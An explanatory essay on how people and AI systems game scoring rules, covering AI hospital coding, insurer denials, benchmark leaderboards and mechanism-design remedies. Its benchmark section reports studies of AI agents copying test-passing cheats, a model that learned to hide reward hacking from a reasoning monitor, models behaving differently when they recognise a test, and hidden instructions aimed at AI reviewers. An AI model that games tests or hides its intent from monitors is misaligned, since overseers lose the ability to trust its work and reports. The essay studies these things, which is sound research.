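The most detailed figures on hospitals come from insurers, who want to pay less. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents 31 insurance companies covering more than 100 million people, estimated that more intensive coding cost them $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this. The total is less than $5 a year for each person covered.

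Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* had earlier estimated the nationwide effect at about $2.3 billion, most of it outside hospital stays. The two estimates cover different populations and types of care, so they don't show that the effect shrank.

The association bases its case on a mismatch between diagnoses and treatment. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) examined anemia from blood loss among women who gave birth, comparing hospitals where this diagnosis had grown by more than 30% with all the others.

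| Share of maternity stays | Fast-growing hospitals, spring 2022 | Fast-growing hospitals, early 2025 | Other hospitals, spring 2022 | Other hospitals, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an anemia diagnosis | 4.0% | 12.3% | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| With a blood transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Transfusions per 100 anemia diagnoses | 20 | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Wennberg and colleagues argue that if patients had become sicker, transfusions would have risen much more than they did. But the fast-growing hospitals started out recording anemia only half as often as the others, so part of the increase in diagnoses may have been these hospitals catching up with the others' recording. By 2025 they gave 10 transfusions per 100 anemia diagnoses, not far below the 13 at other hospitals. Doctors often treat milder anemia with iron, so a diagnosis without a transfusion may still be correct.

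An insurer's audit of patients' charts gives stronger evidence. At one hospital system, the share of maternity patients with this anemia diagnosis rose from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. The insurer's own obstetrician reviewed a set of cases and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for anemia. That suggests serious overcoding, but the system was one of the most extreme in the country, and the insurer had a stake in the result.

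The researchers also didn't measure which hospitals used AI. They inferred its role from the timing and from public announcements. Coded severity was rising long before these tools existed, so AI may have sped up something hospitals were already doing. The researchers cite a government report that found the same trend in Medicare hospital stays from 2014 to 2019.

Razia Hashmi, an official at the association, accepted that there "may be an element of correct coding" but thought inflated coding was more likely, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (2026). Vendors say their tools correct years of incomplete records (LaPointe, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, 2026). The American Hospital Association calls the insurers' claims unsubstantiated in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) and points to other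 causes, including an aging population. Aging is a poor explanation for a threefold rise in one diagnosis among new mothers within three years. Better recording could explain some of the rise, but only more chart audits, preferably by auditors neither side pays, could show how much.

### What successful appeals say about denials

Insurers initially deny about one in ten requests for prior authorization. In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appeal only 12% of denials, but 82% of those appeals succeed, according to KFF, a health research organization that analyzed data insurers must report to the government. KFF also found that in plans sold on the government's HealthCare.gov website, insurers refused 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2023. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of these refusals, and insurers reversed 44% of the ones they appealed.

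The 82% reversal rate for Medicare Advantage denials covers only those that were appealed, so it may not reflect the share of all denials that are wrong. A 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleged that an algorithm had a 90% error rate because more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. UnitedHealth said the tool did not make coverage decisions.

Out of 1,000 denials, 120 lead to an appeal and about 98 of those appeals (82%) succeed, so insurers reverse about 10% of all denials. Nobody has tested the other 880, so the share that should be reversed could be anywhere from 10%, if all 880 were correct, to 98%, if all were wrong. As with YouTube's removals, strong cases are probably overrepresented among the appeals, which would put the true share well below 82%. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know they can.

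A denial reversed on appeal wasn't always a mistake on the evidence the insurer had, because the appeal may have supplied a missing document. Optum Rx, which manages drug benefits, and the Cleveland Clinic tested software that identifies the requirements and gathers the evidence before a provider submits a request. Optum reported 68% fewer denials for missing information and 88% fewer appeals. A less scrupulous provider's software could use the same requirements to learn what to write.

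A random sample gives a better estimate of wrongful denials. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department published a review of a sample of denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued during one week in June 2019. Reviewers found that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests and 18% of the denied payment requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. Both figures are far below 82%, though the sample predates today's AI tools. Even these rates matter, because a wrongful denial can delay or prevent treatment.

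AI-written appeals could make wrongful denials less profitable, because insurers now keep the savings from nearly every denial that nobody contests. Weaker cases would also reach appeal, so the share of successful appeals could fall even if insurers' decisions stayed just as bad.

### Auditing the records

Medicare audits Medicare Advantage plans by checking whether medical records support the diagnosis codes for a sample of each plan's members. Audits of payments from 2011 to 2013 found that the government had overpaid by 5% to 8%. In May 2025, officials said they would increase the number of plans audited each year from about 60 to all eligible plans, about 550.

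How well audits deter overbilling depends on whether the government can apply the error rate in the sample to the whole plan. Suppose auditors sample 200 of a plan's 100,000 members and find an average overpayment of $100. The plan would owe $20,000 for the sample alone, but $10 million if the average were applied to every member. A 2023 rule allowed the larger recovery, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down on procedural grounds in September 2025. Prosecutors can still seek larger sums. Trilliant Health notes that Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to resolve allegations of fraudulent coding.

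These audits work best against codes that nothing in the record supports, but an AI scribe can add that support as it drafts the note. Dai and colleagues therefore suggest randomly checking signed notes against the audio. Such checks seem worthwhile because doctors at the network Aslim and colleagues studied accepted 80% to 90% of the scribe's text unchanged. But that network kept recordings for only 30 days, so an auditor who arrived a year later would have no audio to check. Keeping recordings longer would create a privacy risk for patients.

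### Paying less for easily inflated diagnoses

Medicare has also changed what it pays for, in line with the general result that a rule should give less weight to data people can manipulate. From 2024 to 2026 it phased in a payment formula for Medicare Advantage that dropped more than 2,000 diagnosis codes, including those for protein-calorie malnutrition. The old formula gave diabetes with complications nearly three times the weight of diabetes without them. The new one weights both equally, so adding a complication no longer raises the payment for diabetes. But a plan whose members really do have more complications also gets no extra diabetes payment for them.

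The government also cuts every plan's risk scores by 5.9% to offset heavier coding. The cut wasn't enough under the old formula. In March 2025, when the new formula was only partly in force, the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, projected that coding would still leave Medicare Advantage scores about 10% higher in 2025 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare.

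A uniform price cut also penalizes practices that haven't inflated their bills. Suppose two equally large practices treat similar patients, and one adopts AI and bills 20% more. Total billing rises by 10%. If the insurer lowers all its prices enough to cancel that rise, the practice with AI still earns 9% more than before, and the other earns 9% less. Hospitals without such tools tend to be smaller, rural or independent, according to government data cited by the Peterson Health Technology Institute. Participants in its workshop suggested lowering prices only for practices whose Level 4 and 5 billing suddenly jumps. That would spare the practice without AI, but it would also penalize a practice whose billing jumped only because it had begun to keep complete records.

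### Requiring a person to decide

Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from letting AI refuse care as medically unnecessary. A physician or another qualified clinician must make that decision and consider the patient's own history. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025, and Medicare Advantage has its own requirement for clinical review. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict insurers from using AI to lower billing codes. State laws generally don't apply to health plans in which employers pay workers' medical costs themselves, and these plans cover most American workers with job-based coverage.

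Requiring a doctor to sign off on refused claims may have little effect on the decisions. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor was formally responsible for every refusal but could not have read the patient's record in that time. Cigna said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine tests.

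Medicare's WISeR trial now uses AI to help screen requests for a few services that officials consider prone to waste, and clinicians must approve any denial. But Medicare pays the screening companies a share of the spending they prevent, so the companies earn more if their clinicians deny requests. The trial would be more informative if independent clinicians also reviewed a random sample of the denials, including those that nobody appeals.

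## Benchmarks and AI graders

AI developers compare their models on *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks that software usually grades. A high score helps a company sell a model. Companies also use automated grades in training, which adjusts a model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A developer can game a grader by choosing what to submit, and training can teach a model to get high grades without doing the task.

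### Three kinds of grader

A grader with an *answer key* compares the model's final answer with a stored one. It gives full credit for a correct answer even if the model guessed it or had seen it in training. Suppose a model could solve 60% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions without having seen the answers, but its training data included the answers to 200 of the questions. If it gets all 200 right and 60% of the other 800, it scores 68%.

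A *test suite* runs a program that the model has written and checks its output for chosen inputs. A program can pass these tests without working on other inputs. For example, if the suite uses five inputs, a program that only stores the five expected outputs will pass.

An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores an answer or picks the better of two. Developers use judges for essays, advice and other tasks with no single right answer. A judge can score an answer higher for its length, confident wording or familiar style rather than its quality, and LLMs tend to favor their own writing, as they did in the résumé tests.

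### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, an influential leaderboard, relies on human votes. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Software then turns the votes into scores. If two models have scores *A* and *B*, the first should win about

*1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))*

of their contests, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

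*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data on 2 million of these contests. It found that the operator, LMArena, let a few companies test several models privately and choose which one to make public. Meta had 27 private models on the leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had ten between January and March.

Every score depends partly on luck, so the best of many scores is usually too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap was within each score's margin of error of about 20 points, but a company could have published only the higher score. If Meta's 27 models had been equally good and their scores as noisy as these, the best score would have been about 20 points too high on average.

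The simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggest larger gains, but the paper gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says the numbers behind the 100-point claim are unrelated to Chatbot Arena. LMArena simulated 50 identical submissions and found an effect about a tenth as large.

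Companies usually test variants that differ from one another, so choosing the highest scorer can select a better model as well as benefit from luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them.

LMArena said that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a software developer, objected that companies can still test dozens of models and release the one that scored best. If LMArena counted only votes cast after the release, lucky test results would no longer inflate the score. But the company would still have picked the model that Arena voters like best, which may not be the most useful one elsewhere.

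The best evidence that a model can improve on the Arena without improving generally comes from Singh and colleagues, who trained models with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a benchmark that resembles the Arena. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% but did little for other tasks. Singh and colleagues also estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. Both companies could therefore have trained models this way, but the estimates don't show that they did.

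The two sides also disagree about how much of the data went to open models, mostly because they define "open" differently. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% and put the share at 40.9%. According to the study, 8.9% went to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

Eight of the study's 13 researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. The researchers recommend that LMArena publish every score permanently and limit each company to a few private models at a time, for example three. Publishing every score would let readers see how many attempts a company made to get its best one. The Decoder reported that LMArena was reviewing some of the recommendations but disputed that testing several variants automatically gives an advantage.

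### AI agents that copy each other's cheating

*Reward hacking* means earning a passing grade by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether it spreads among AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks with little human direction. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. About 80% of the agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

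Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the software had accepted it.

The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna from several of the experiments.

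| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
| The same kind of cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed and almost always rejected | 34% |

Rejecting cheats reduced the cheating, but agents that saw a rejected cheat still cheated about five times as often as agents working alone. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because an accepted cheat may act as permission, and because any working cheat shows them how to pass. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission, but agents can still see the method in the record. Vaid proposes testing whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread.

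Some of the evidence that apparent permission leads agents to cheat comes from agents that had no example to copy. When the instructions said that the software would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. In teams with an empty record and no such sentence in the instructions, 4 of 68 agents cheated. The sentence was true and did not cancel the rule against cheating, so a developer could easily include a similar one without expecting harm.

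Honest agents could reduce cheating by posting a warning in the team's chat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not yet labeled the cheat, compared with 82% if it had already marked the cheat as accepted.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbors' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, after seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Whether cheating carries over to a new problem therefore seems to depend mostly on what remains in the conversation.

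Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, from 9% to 86%, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it was shown an accepted cheat. This doesn't settle which company's models are more honest, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

These rates probably exceed those in ordinary programming, where honest code can usually pass the tests. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But real projects sometimes have faulty tests, and agents that share a code repository there can also see each other's work.

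### Are LLM judges getting better?

Early LLM judges were easy to fool. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gave the same answer to every question. The model won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses an LLM judge, even though the benchmark adjusts for answer length. It also scored among the best on two other benchmarks.

The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments did much better, approving only one of 172 cheats. It used gpt-5.6-luna, the same model as the agents that cheated so readily, so a model can recognize a cheat in someone else's work even if it would copy that cheat itself. But a reviewer that rejected everything would have caught all 172, so a developer would also need to know how often the AI reviewer approves honest work.

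Finding code written to suit a test is also easier than judging which of two essays is better, because the cheat is visible in the code and breaks a stated rule. Roy and colleagues' tests with résumés showed that recent models can still fail when the work they grade contains text meant to steer them. Nobody seems to have repeated the null-model experiment with the newest judges, so it's unclear how they would do.

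### Penalizing a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets developers check it for signs of reward hacking. Developers might then want to penalize reasoning that mentions a shortcut. Google did this by accident, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model.

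Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results in which words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in a model's reasoning during training, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the run began with 100 hacks and ended with 126, the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the penalty was working.

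In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. This was only one small run, but Vaid cites an earlier experiment with the same pattern, in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning kept hacking but stopped revealing their intent. Once training rewards a model for clean reasoning, that reasoning becomes a poor guide to what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's accident as an example of why the company does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

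### When a model recognizes a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, much as Volkswagen's cars did, and its score then shows only how it behaves under test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how this affects the evidence from testing. Suppose there is an even chance that a coding model is unsafe, and an unsafe model would write insecure code in 1% of tasks. If the model writes no insecure code in 1,000 tests, the chance that it is unsafe falls below 1 in 20,000. But if an unsafe model can recognize tests and behave well in all of them, the same result leaves the chance at 50%.

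### Secret tests and what their scores reveal

A *holdout* is test material kept secret from those being tested. A model can't memorize answers that were never in its training data, and a program can't store outputs for inputs its author has never seen. Vaid recommends that a system accept an agent's code only after the code passes hidden tests.

A model may still suspect that hidden tests exist. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, recorded a model working on an impossible coding task. In its reasoning, the model considered what hidden tests might check after it submitted its answer.

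Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for errors or bias. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of leaving such evaluations to private organizations. An organization has a conflict of interest like that of Gujarat's old auditors if it also sells services to the developers whose models it grades. The public can't see the questions to judge whether the conflict has affected them.

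A holdout also becomes less reliable with use, because each score reveals a little about the hidden answers. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) simulated a machine-learning contest with 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers. A contestant who guesses at random gets about half of them right, but some sets of guesses do slightly better by luck, and combining those sets produces a better score. With 1,000 sets of guesses, apparent accuracy would rise to about 61%, but accuracy on questions that don't count toward the leaderboard would stay at 50%, because the contestant has learned nothing about the problem.

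Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning contests, limits how often contestants can submit. It also picks the winners using a second set of hidden answers that it doesn't use until the contest ends. This protects the prizes but not the public leaderboard, which can be wrong for months.

### The Ladder

Moritz Hardt, who also helped develop the strategic classification model, and Avrim Blum proposed a remedy called the Ladder. This leaderboard reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The table shows how it works with a margin of one percentage point and scores rounded to the nearest point.

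| Submission | Measured accuracy | Score needed for an update | Score the Ladder reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | none | 70% |
| 2 | 70.9% | above 71% | 70% |
| 3 | 71.4% | above 71% | 71% |
| 4 | 71.8% | above 72% | 71% |
| 5 | 73.2% | above 72% | 73% |

The contestant never learns that the second submission scored 0.6 points higher than the first, a difference that could easily be due to luck. With a one-point margin, the reported score can improve at most about 100 times, however many submissions there are, which limits how much the contestant can learn about the hidden answers.

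Suppose contestants make *k* submissions and the leaderboard scores them on *n* hidden answers. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error stays within a limit roughly proportional to the cube root of (log *k*)/*n*. An ordinary leaderboard's error can grow as the square root of *k*/*n*. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions can therefore multiply an ordinary leaderboard's error by ten, at least until the error gets very large, but raises the Ladder's limit by only about 26%. Hardt later showed in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) that adding randomness to the Ladder makes its error shrink faster as *n* grows.

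The researchers also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest, using a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically. The resulting rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, with no statistically significant differences. Kaggle's own leaderboard had been fairly accurate in that contest, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition. The evidence that it stops gaming comes from the proof and from the simulated attack, in which its error stayed small.

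The Ladder doesn't report real improvements smaller than the margin. It relies on what the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the leaderboard principle, the assumption that researchers care only whether a model beats the previous best. A company comparing small changes to a model would want more detail. The simplest version of the Ladder also tracks each team separately, so a contestant with several accounts can get around it.

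A margin could also make Chatbot Arena's scores less sensitive to luck. With a margin of 20 points, a company whose model had scored 1,052 would get no credit for an identical copy that scored 1,069. But the Ladder can't help if the answers have leaked or the grader rewards the wrong thing.

### Fresh questions, more graders and human checks

An enforcer can write new questions after a developer finishes training a model, so the model can't have memorized the answers. But each new set may be easier or harder than the last, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. Fresh questions also don't help much if developers can train for the general type of question. Chatbot Arena's visitors supply new questions every day, yet training on Arena data still raised scores on a similar benchmark.

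Using several graders helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each wrongly pass 10% of bad answers, and an answer passes if at least two approve it. Only 2.8% of bad answers pass if the judges' errors are independent, but 10% still pass if all three are fooled by the same answers. Combining different kinds of grader is therefore safer than asking three similar LLMs. Vaid used a program to flag possible cheats, then had LLMs read the flagged code without telling them which experimental group it came from. In the first experiment, the LLMs confirmed 78% of the flags. This led to a better program, which was right at least 99% of the time in the next six experiments.

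People can check a random sample of the work that passes. If 1% of passing submissions are cheats, checking 100 of them gives a 63% chance of finding at least one, and checking 300 gives a 95% chance. These figures assume the checker recognizes cheats. Kovařík and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained on people's judgments of whether it had grasped an object, and that learned to look as if it had. A checker needs to examine the work itself, for example by running the code on new inputs, because a system trained on human approval may be good at producing work that only looks right.

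### Machine-checked proof

For some tasks, an enforcer can require a proof and have software check every step. A model can't pass by guessing the final answer or imitating good style, and a proof unlike any seen before still passes if its steps are valid. Publishing the checking rules doesn't make them easier to game. A model that finds a valid proof has done what the enforcer asked, even if it was trained only to satisfy the checker.

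Someone still has to state precisely what the model must prove. If the statement is easier than the intended problem, a valid proof may be useless. If a specification contains the wrong value from one of Vaid's faulty tests, a program that returns that value will be provably correct. People must therefore check the specification carefully, but it is often much shorter than the proof. For an essay or medical advice, nobody can write a specification that covers everything a good answer needs, so an enforcer must return to judges and samples.

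## Designing rules that expect gaming: theory and field tests

Most enforcers can't ask for a machine-checked proof and have to score things that people can fake. They can still plan for faking by giving less weight to whatever is easiest to fake, leaving people unsure how they will be judged, checking some cases and punishing cheats, or charging for entry.

### Less weight on what people can fake

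Raising the cutoff undoes gaming only if everyone can fake about the same number of points. When some people are much better at gaming than others, a high score may reflect quality or skill at gaming. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) work out how much weight an enforcer should give such a score.

In their model, people game more when the score counts for more. In a simple version, a person's score is

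*score = q + w × g*

where *q* is the person's quality, *g* is their gaming ability and *w* is the weight the enforcer gives the score. The enforcer multiplies the score by *w*, adds a constant to correct for the average amount of gaming, and wants the result to match *q*. If quality and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the average squared error is

*(1 − w)² + w⁴*

The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real differences in quality, and the second is the error from rewarding gaming.

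| Weight on the score | Error from neglecting quality | Error from rewarding gaming | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An enforcer who studied people before they had any reason to game would give the score a weight of 1. Once people respond, that weight does no better than ignoring the score. If the enforcer keeps re-estimating the weight from new data, it gets 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and settles at 0.68. That is the best weight for the data the enforcer then has, but a weight of 0.59 gives a smaller error because people game less and their scores become more informative.

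The enforcer has to stick to the lower weight of 0.59 even though the new data would support 0.74, because raising it would bring the gaming back. The enforcer also needs enough market power to change how people behave. A bank that underused credit scores would put itself at a disadvantage, while borrowers would go on gaming their scores for the other banks. The advice therefore suits a dominant search engine better than one college among many.

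The result can reverse if gaming ability is itself useful, for example if students who prepare well for tests also do well at college. In this example, it reverses once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the enforcer is looking for.

AI could raise or lower the best weight. If it doubles everyone's gaming, the differences between people double too, so the best weight falls from 0.59 to 0.42 and the error rises from 0.29 to 0.46. If AI instead helps the weakest gamers most and halves the differences, the best weight rises to 0.77 and the error falls to 0.14. An equal boost for everyone does no harm in this model, because the enforcer can subtract it and the scale has no top score.

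### A field test in Kenya

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) tested a rule of this type with money at stake. Some lenders in Kenya decide who gets small loans by analyzing how applicants use their phones. Regulations kept the researchers from lending, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to what it predicted about them. The study included 1,557 people in Nairobi.

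In some weeks, the app paid the same amount whatever people did, so the researchers could observe their normal behavior. In other weeks, it offered randomly chosen payments for changing one behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behavior was to fake. The number of texts people sent was about 14 times as responsive to payment as the number of calls they made. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behavior as someone at the 10th.

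The researchers then offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use resembled that of a certain type of person, such as a high earner. They compared a standard prediction rule with one adjusted for the gaming they expected. The standard income rule added 0.63 cents for each call a person made and subtracted 0.40 cents for each text they sent. The adjusted rule reduced the weight on calls slightly, to 0.54 cents, and the weight on texts much more, to 0.11 cents.

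The app showed the formula to some participants, chosen at random, and gave them a calculator that showed what any change in behavior would earn. In one example from the study's online appendix (Björkegren and colleagues, 2026), people lost 1 shilling for every ten texts they sent and gained 5 for every ten calls they made.

The table shows the typical error in weekly payments, across income and all the other characteristics the app tried to predict.

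| | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When the formula was disclosed, the adjusted rule's error was 11% smaller than the standard rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). The difference under secrecy could be due to chance, as could the difference for the income rule on its own. Disclosing the standard rule instead of keeping it secret raised the error by 23%. Disclosing the adjusted rule raised it by 9.3% from the same baseline.

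The app was not good at finding high earners. Phone behavior explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so even without gaming, the income rule would have been only about 1% more accurate than paying everyone the same amount. The study is better evidence on how to limit the damage from gaming than on whether phone use is a good basis for a loan.

An AI agent that sent texts or placed calls for its owner would make the estimated costs of gaming out of date. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, the 2020 version of the study, simulated an enforcer who thought gaming cost twice as much as it did and overlooked how changing one behavior affects others. The resulting rule's error was more than five times as large as with correct costs, but still less than 1% of the standard rule's. Gaming does enormous harm in the simulated example, so the advantage over the standard rule would usually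 be smaller.

Retraining the rule on new data is a common alternative, but it can cycle without settling, as Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter did. In another simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, each retrained version looked accurate on its training data but did badly once people responded to it.

Measuring again how hard each behavior is to change takes time and money. As a shortcut, the researchers asked 171 people to guess how much others would change each behavior, but the guesses correlated only weakly with the experimental results (0.30). Enforcers could also have AI agents try to game a draft rule before adopting it. This would be most informative where the real participants use similar agents.

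### Secrecy and randomness

In Kenya, keeping the formula secret worked well for a week at a time. When people could see the formula, 75% of the estimated changes in behavior went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 39% when they could not. But the researchers never gave anyone a secret rule after showing them the formula for the same characteristic, whereas a real lender can't prevent its customers from learning over time. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a scammer who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule over several months, then took $30,000 in a day.

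Uncertainty about what will count can change behavior even if people know everything that might. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) study an employer who wants two tasks done and a worker who alone knows which is easier.

Suppose an inspector works nine hours a day, and an easy case takes one hour and a hard case two. If every case pays $10, the inspector can earn $90 from nine easy cases but only $60 from three of each. Now suppose the employer pays $20 per case, but only for one type, chosen by a coin toss after the work is done. Nine easy cases then pay either $180 or nothing, while three of each pay a guaranteed $60. An inspector who strongly dislikes risk will do both types. One who cares only about average pay will still do the easy cases, which earn $90 on average.

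The scheme therefore works only if people dislike risk, and it makes their pay less predictable. Ederer and colleagues find that uncertain schemes produce more balanced work but impose more risk for a given amount of effort. They also identify conditions in which such schemes still beat transparent ones.

A job applicant with only one chance may respond to uncertainty as the cautious inspector does, but a spammer with 10,000 pages can try many approaches and care only about the average result. AI makes it easier to submit many versions and learn from the verdicts, so secrecy is less effective wherever people can keep trying. Limiting attempts helps, as do leaderboards like the Ladder that reveal less about each score.

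Braverman and Garg argue that randomness can also make decisions more accurate and reduce spending on gaming when everyone knows the odds. In the earlier example, a faked point costs 0.2, and people of quality 50 to 59 fake perfect scores along with everyone who deserves to pass. If the enforcer passes only a random 80% of those with perfect scores, a perfect score is worth 8 instead of 10. Someone of quality 60 will still spend 8 on faking, but someone of quality 59 would need to spend 8.2 and gives up.

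If quality is spread evenly, the enforcer now makes eight mistakes per 100 people instead of ten. An enforcer might still reasonably prefer the original ten, which were undeserving people who passed, because all eight are deserving people who lost a lottery.

Secrecy also harms honest people. Someone who doesn't know the criteria can't tell whether a rejection was a mistake or what to improve, and can't appeal effectively because they can't show that the enforcer used wrong information. Björkegren and colleagues point out that secrecy conflicts with demands for a "right to explanation", and that EU data protection law requires meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. Secrets may also leak unevenly, to people with inside contacts or paid advisers. Enforcers can avoid much of this harm by publishing the criteria and keeping secret only which cases they will check.

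### Random checks with penalties

Suppose a cheat gains 100 if nobody catches them and loses 900 if the enforcer does. If the enforcer checks one case in ten and every check finds the truth, a cheat gains 100 nine times for each time they lose 900, so cheating brings no profit. In general, the enforcer has to check this share of cases:

*share = gain / (gain + loss)*

Now suppose accounts are disposable, so a cheat who is caught loses only 100. Checking one case in ten would leave a cheat with an average profit of 80 per attempt, and the enforcer would have to check half of all cases to remove that profit. If checks caught only half the cheats they examined, the enforcer would need to check one case in five when the loss is 900, and every case when it is 100.

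An enforcer can save money by checking less and punishing more severely, but this may harm honest people. If 1% of checks wrongly find a violation, checking 10,000 honest people once each would wrongly flag about 100 of them.

| Penalty | Share of cases to check | Honest people wrongly punished | Their total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in two | 50 | 5,000 |
| 900 | one in ten | 10 | 9,000 |
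| 9,900 | one in a hundred | 1 | 9,900 |

The harshest penalty needs the fewest checks but causes the greatest total loss, all of which falls on one person. If AI makes checking cheaper, the enforcer can check more often and use milder penalties.

AI also makes cheating more profitable. If it saves a cheater 50 in effort, the gain rises from 100 to 150 and the loss from being caught falls from 900 to 850. The enforcer then has to check 15% of cases instead of 10%. Its total spending on checks still falls if AI cuts the cost of each check by more than a third, or by more than two-thirds if the number of cases also doubles.

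The checks must also stay accurate when people try to fool the AI doing them. *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* models this problem in peer review, where authors can hide instructions to the AI in their papers. If AI reviews are cheap, human referees may leave all the work to the AI, and if those reviews are also poor, the system can collapse. In the model, a moderate chance of detection can help, because then only authors with weak papers hide instructions. A referee who finds an instruction learns that the paper is probably weak, and referees start reading some papers themselves. This benefit depends on the AI reviews being poor, so it isn't a general argument for tolerating hidden instructions.

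### A price on entry

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed in 1992 that each email should require computing time from the sender instead of a fee. In this approach, called *proof-of-work*, the sender's computer has to solve a puzzle that takes much longer to solve than to check. In Hashcash, the best-known version, the computer tries one value after another until a code computed from that value, the time and the recipient's address starts with enough zeros. Each solution is valid for only one recipient, so a spammer who writes to a million people needs a million solutions.

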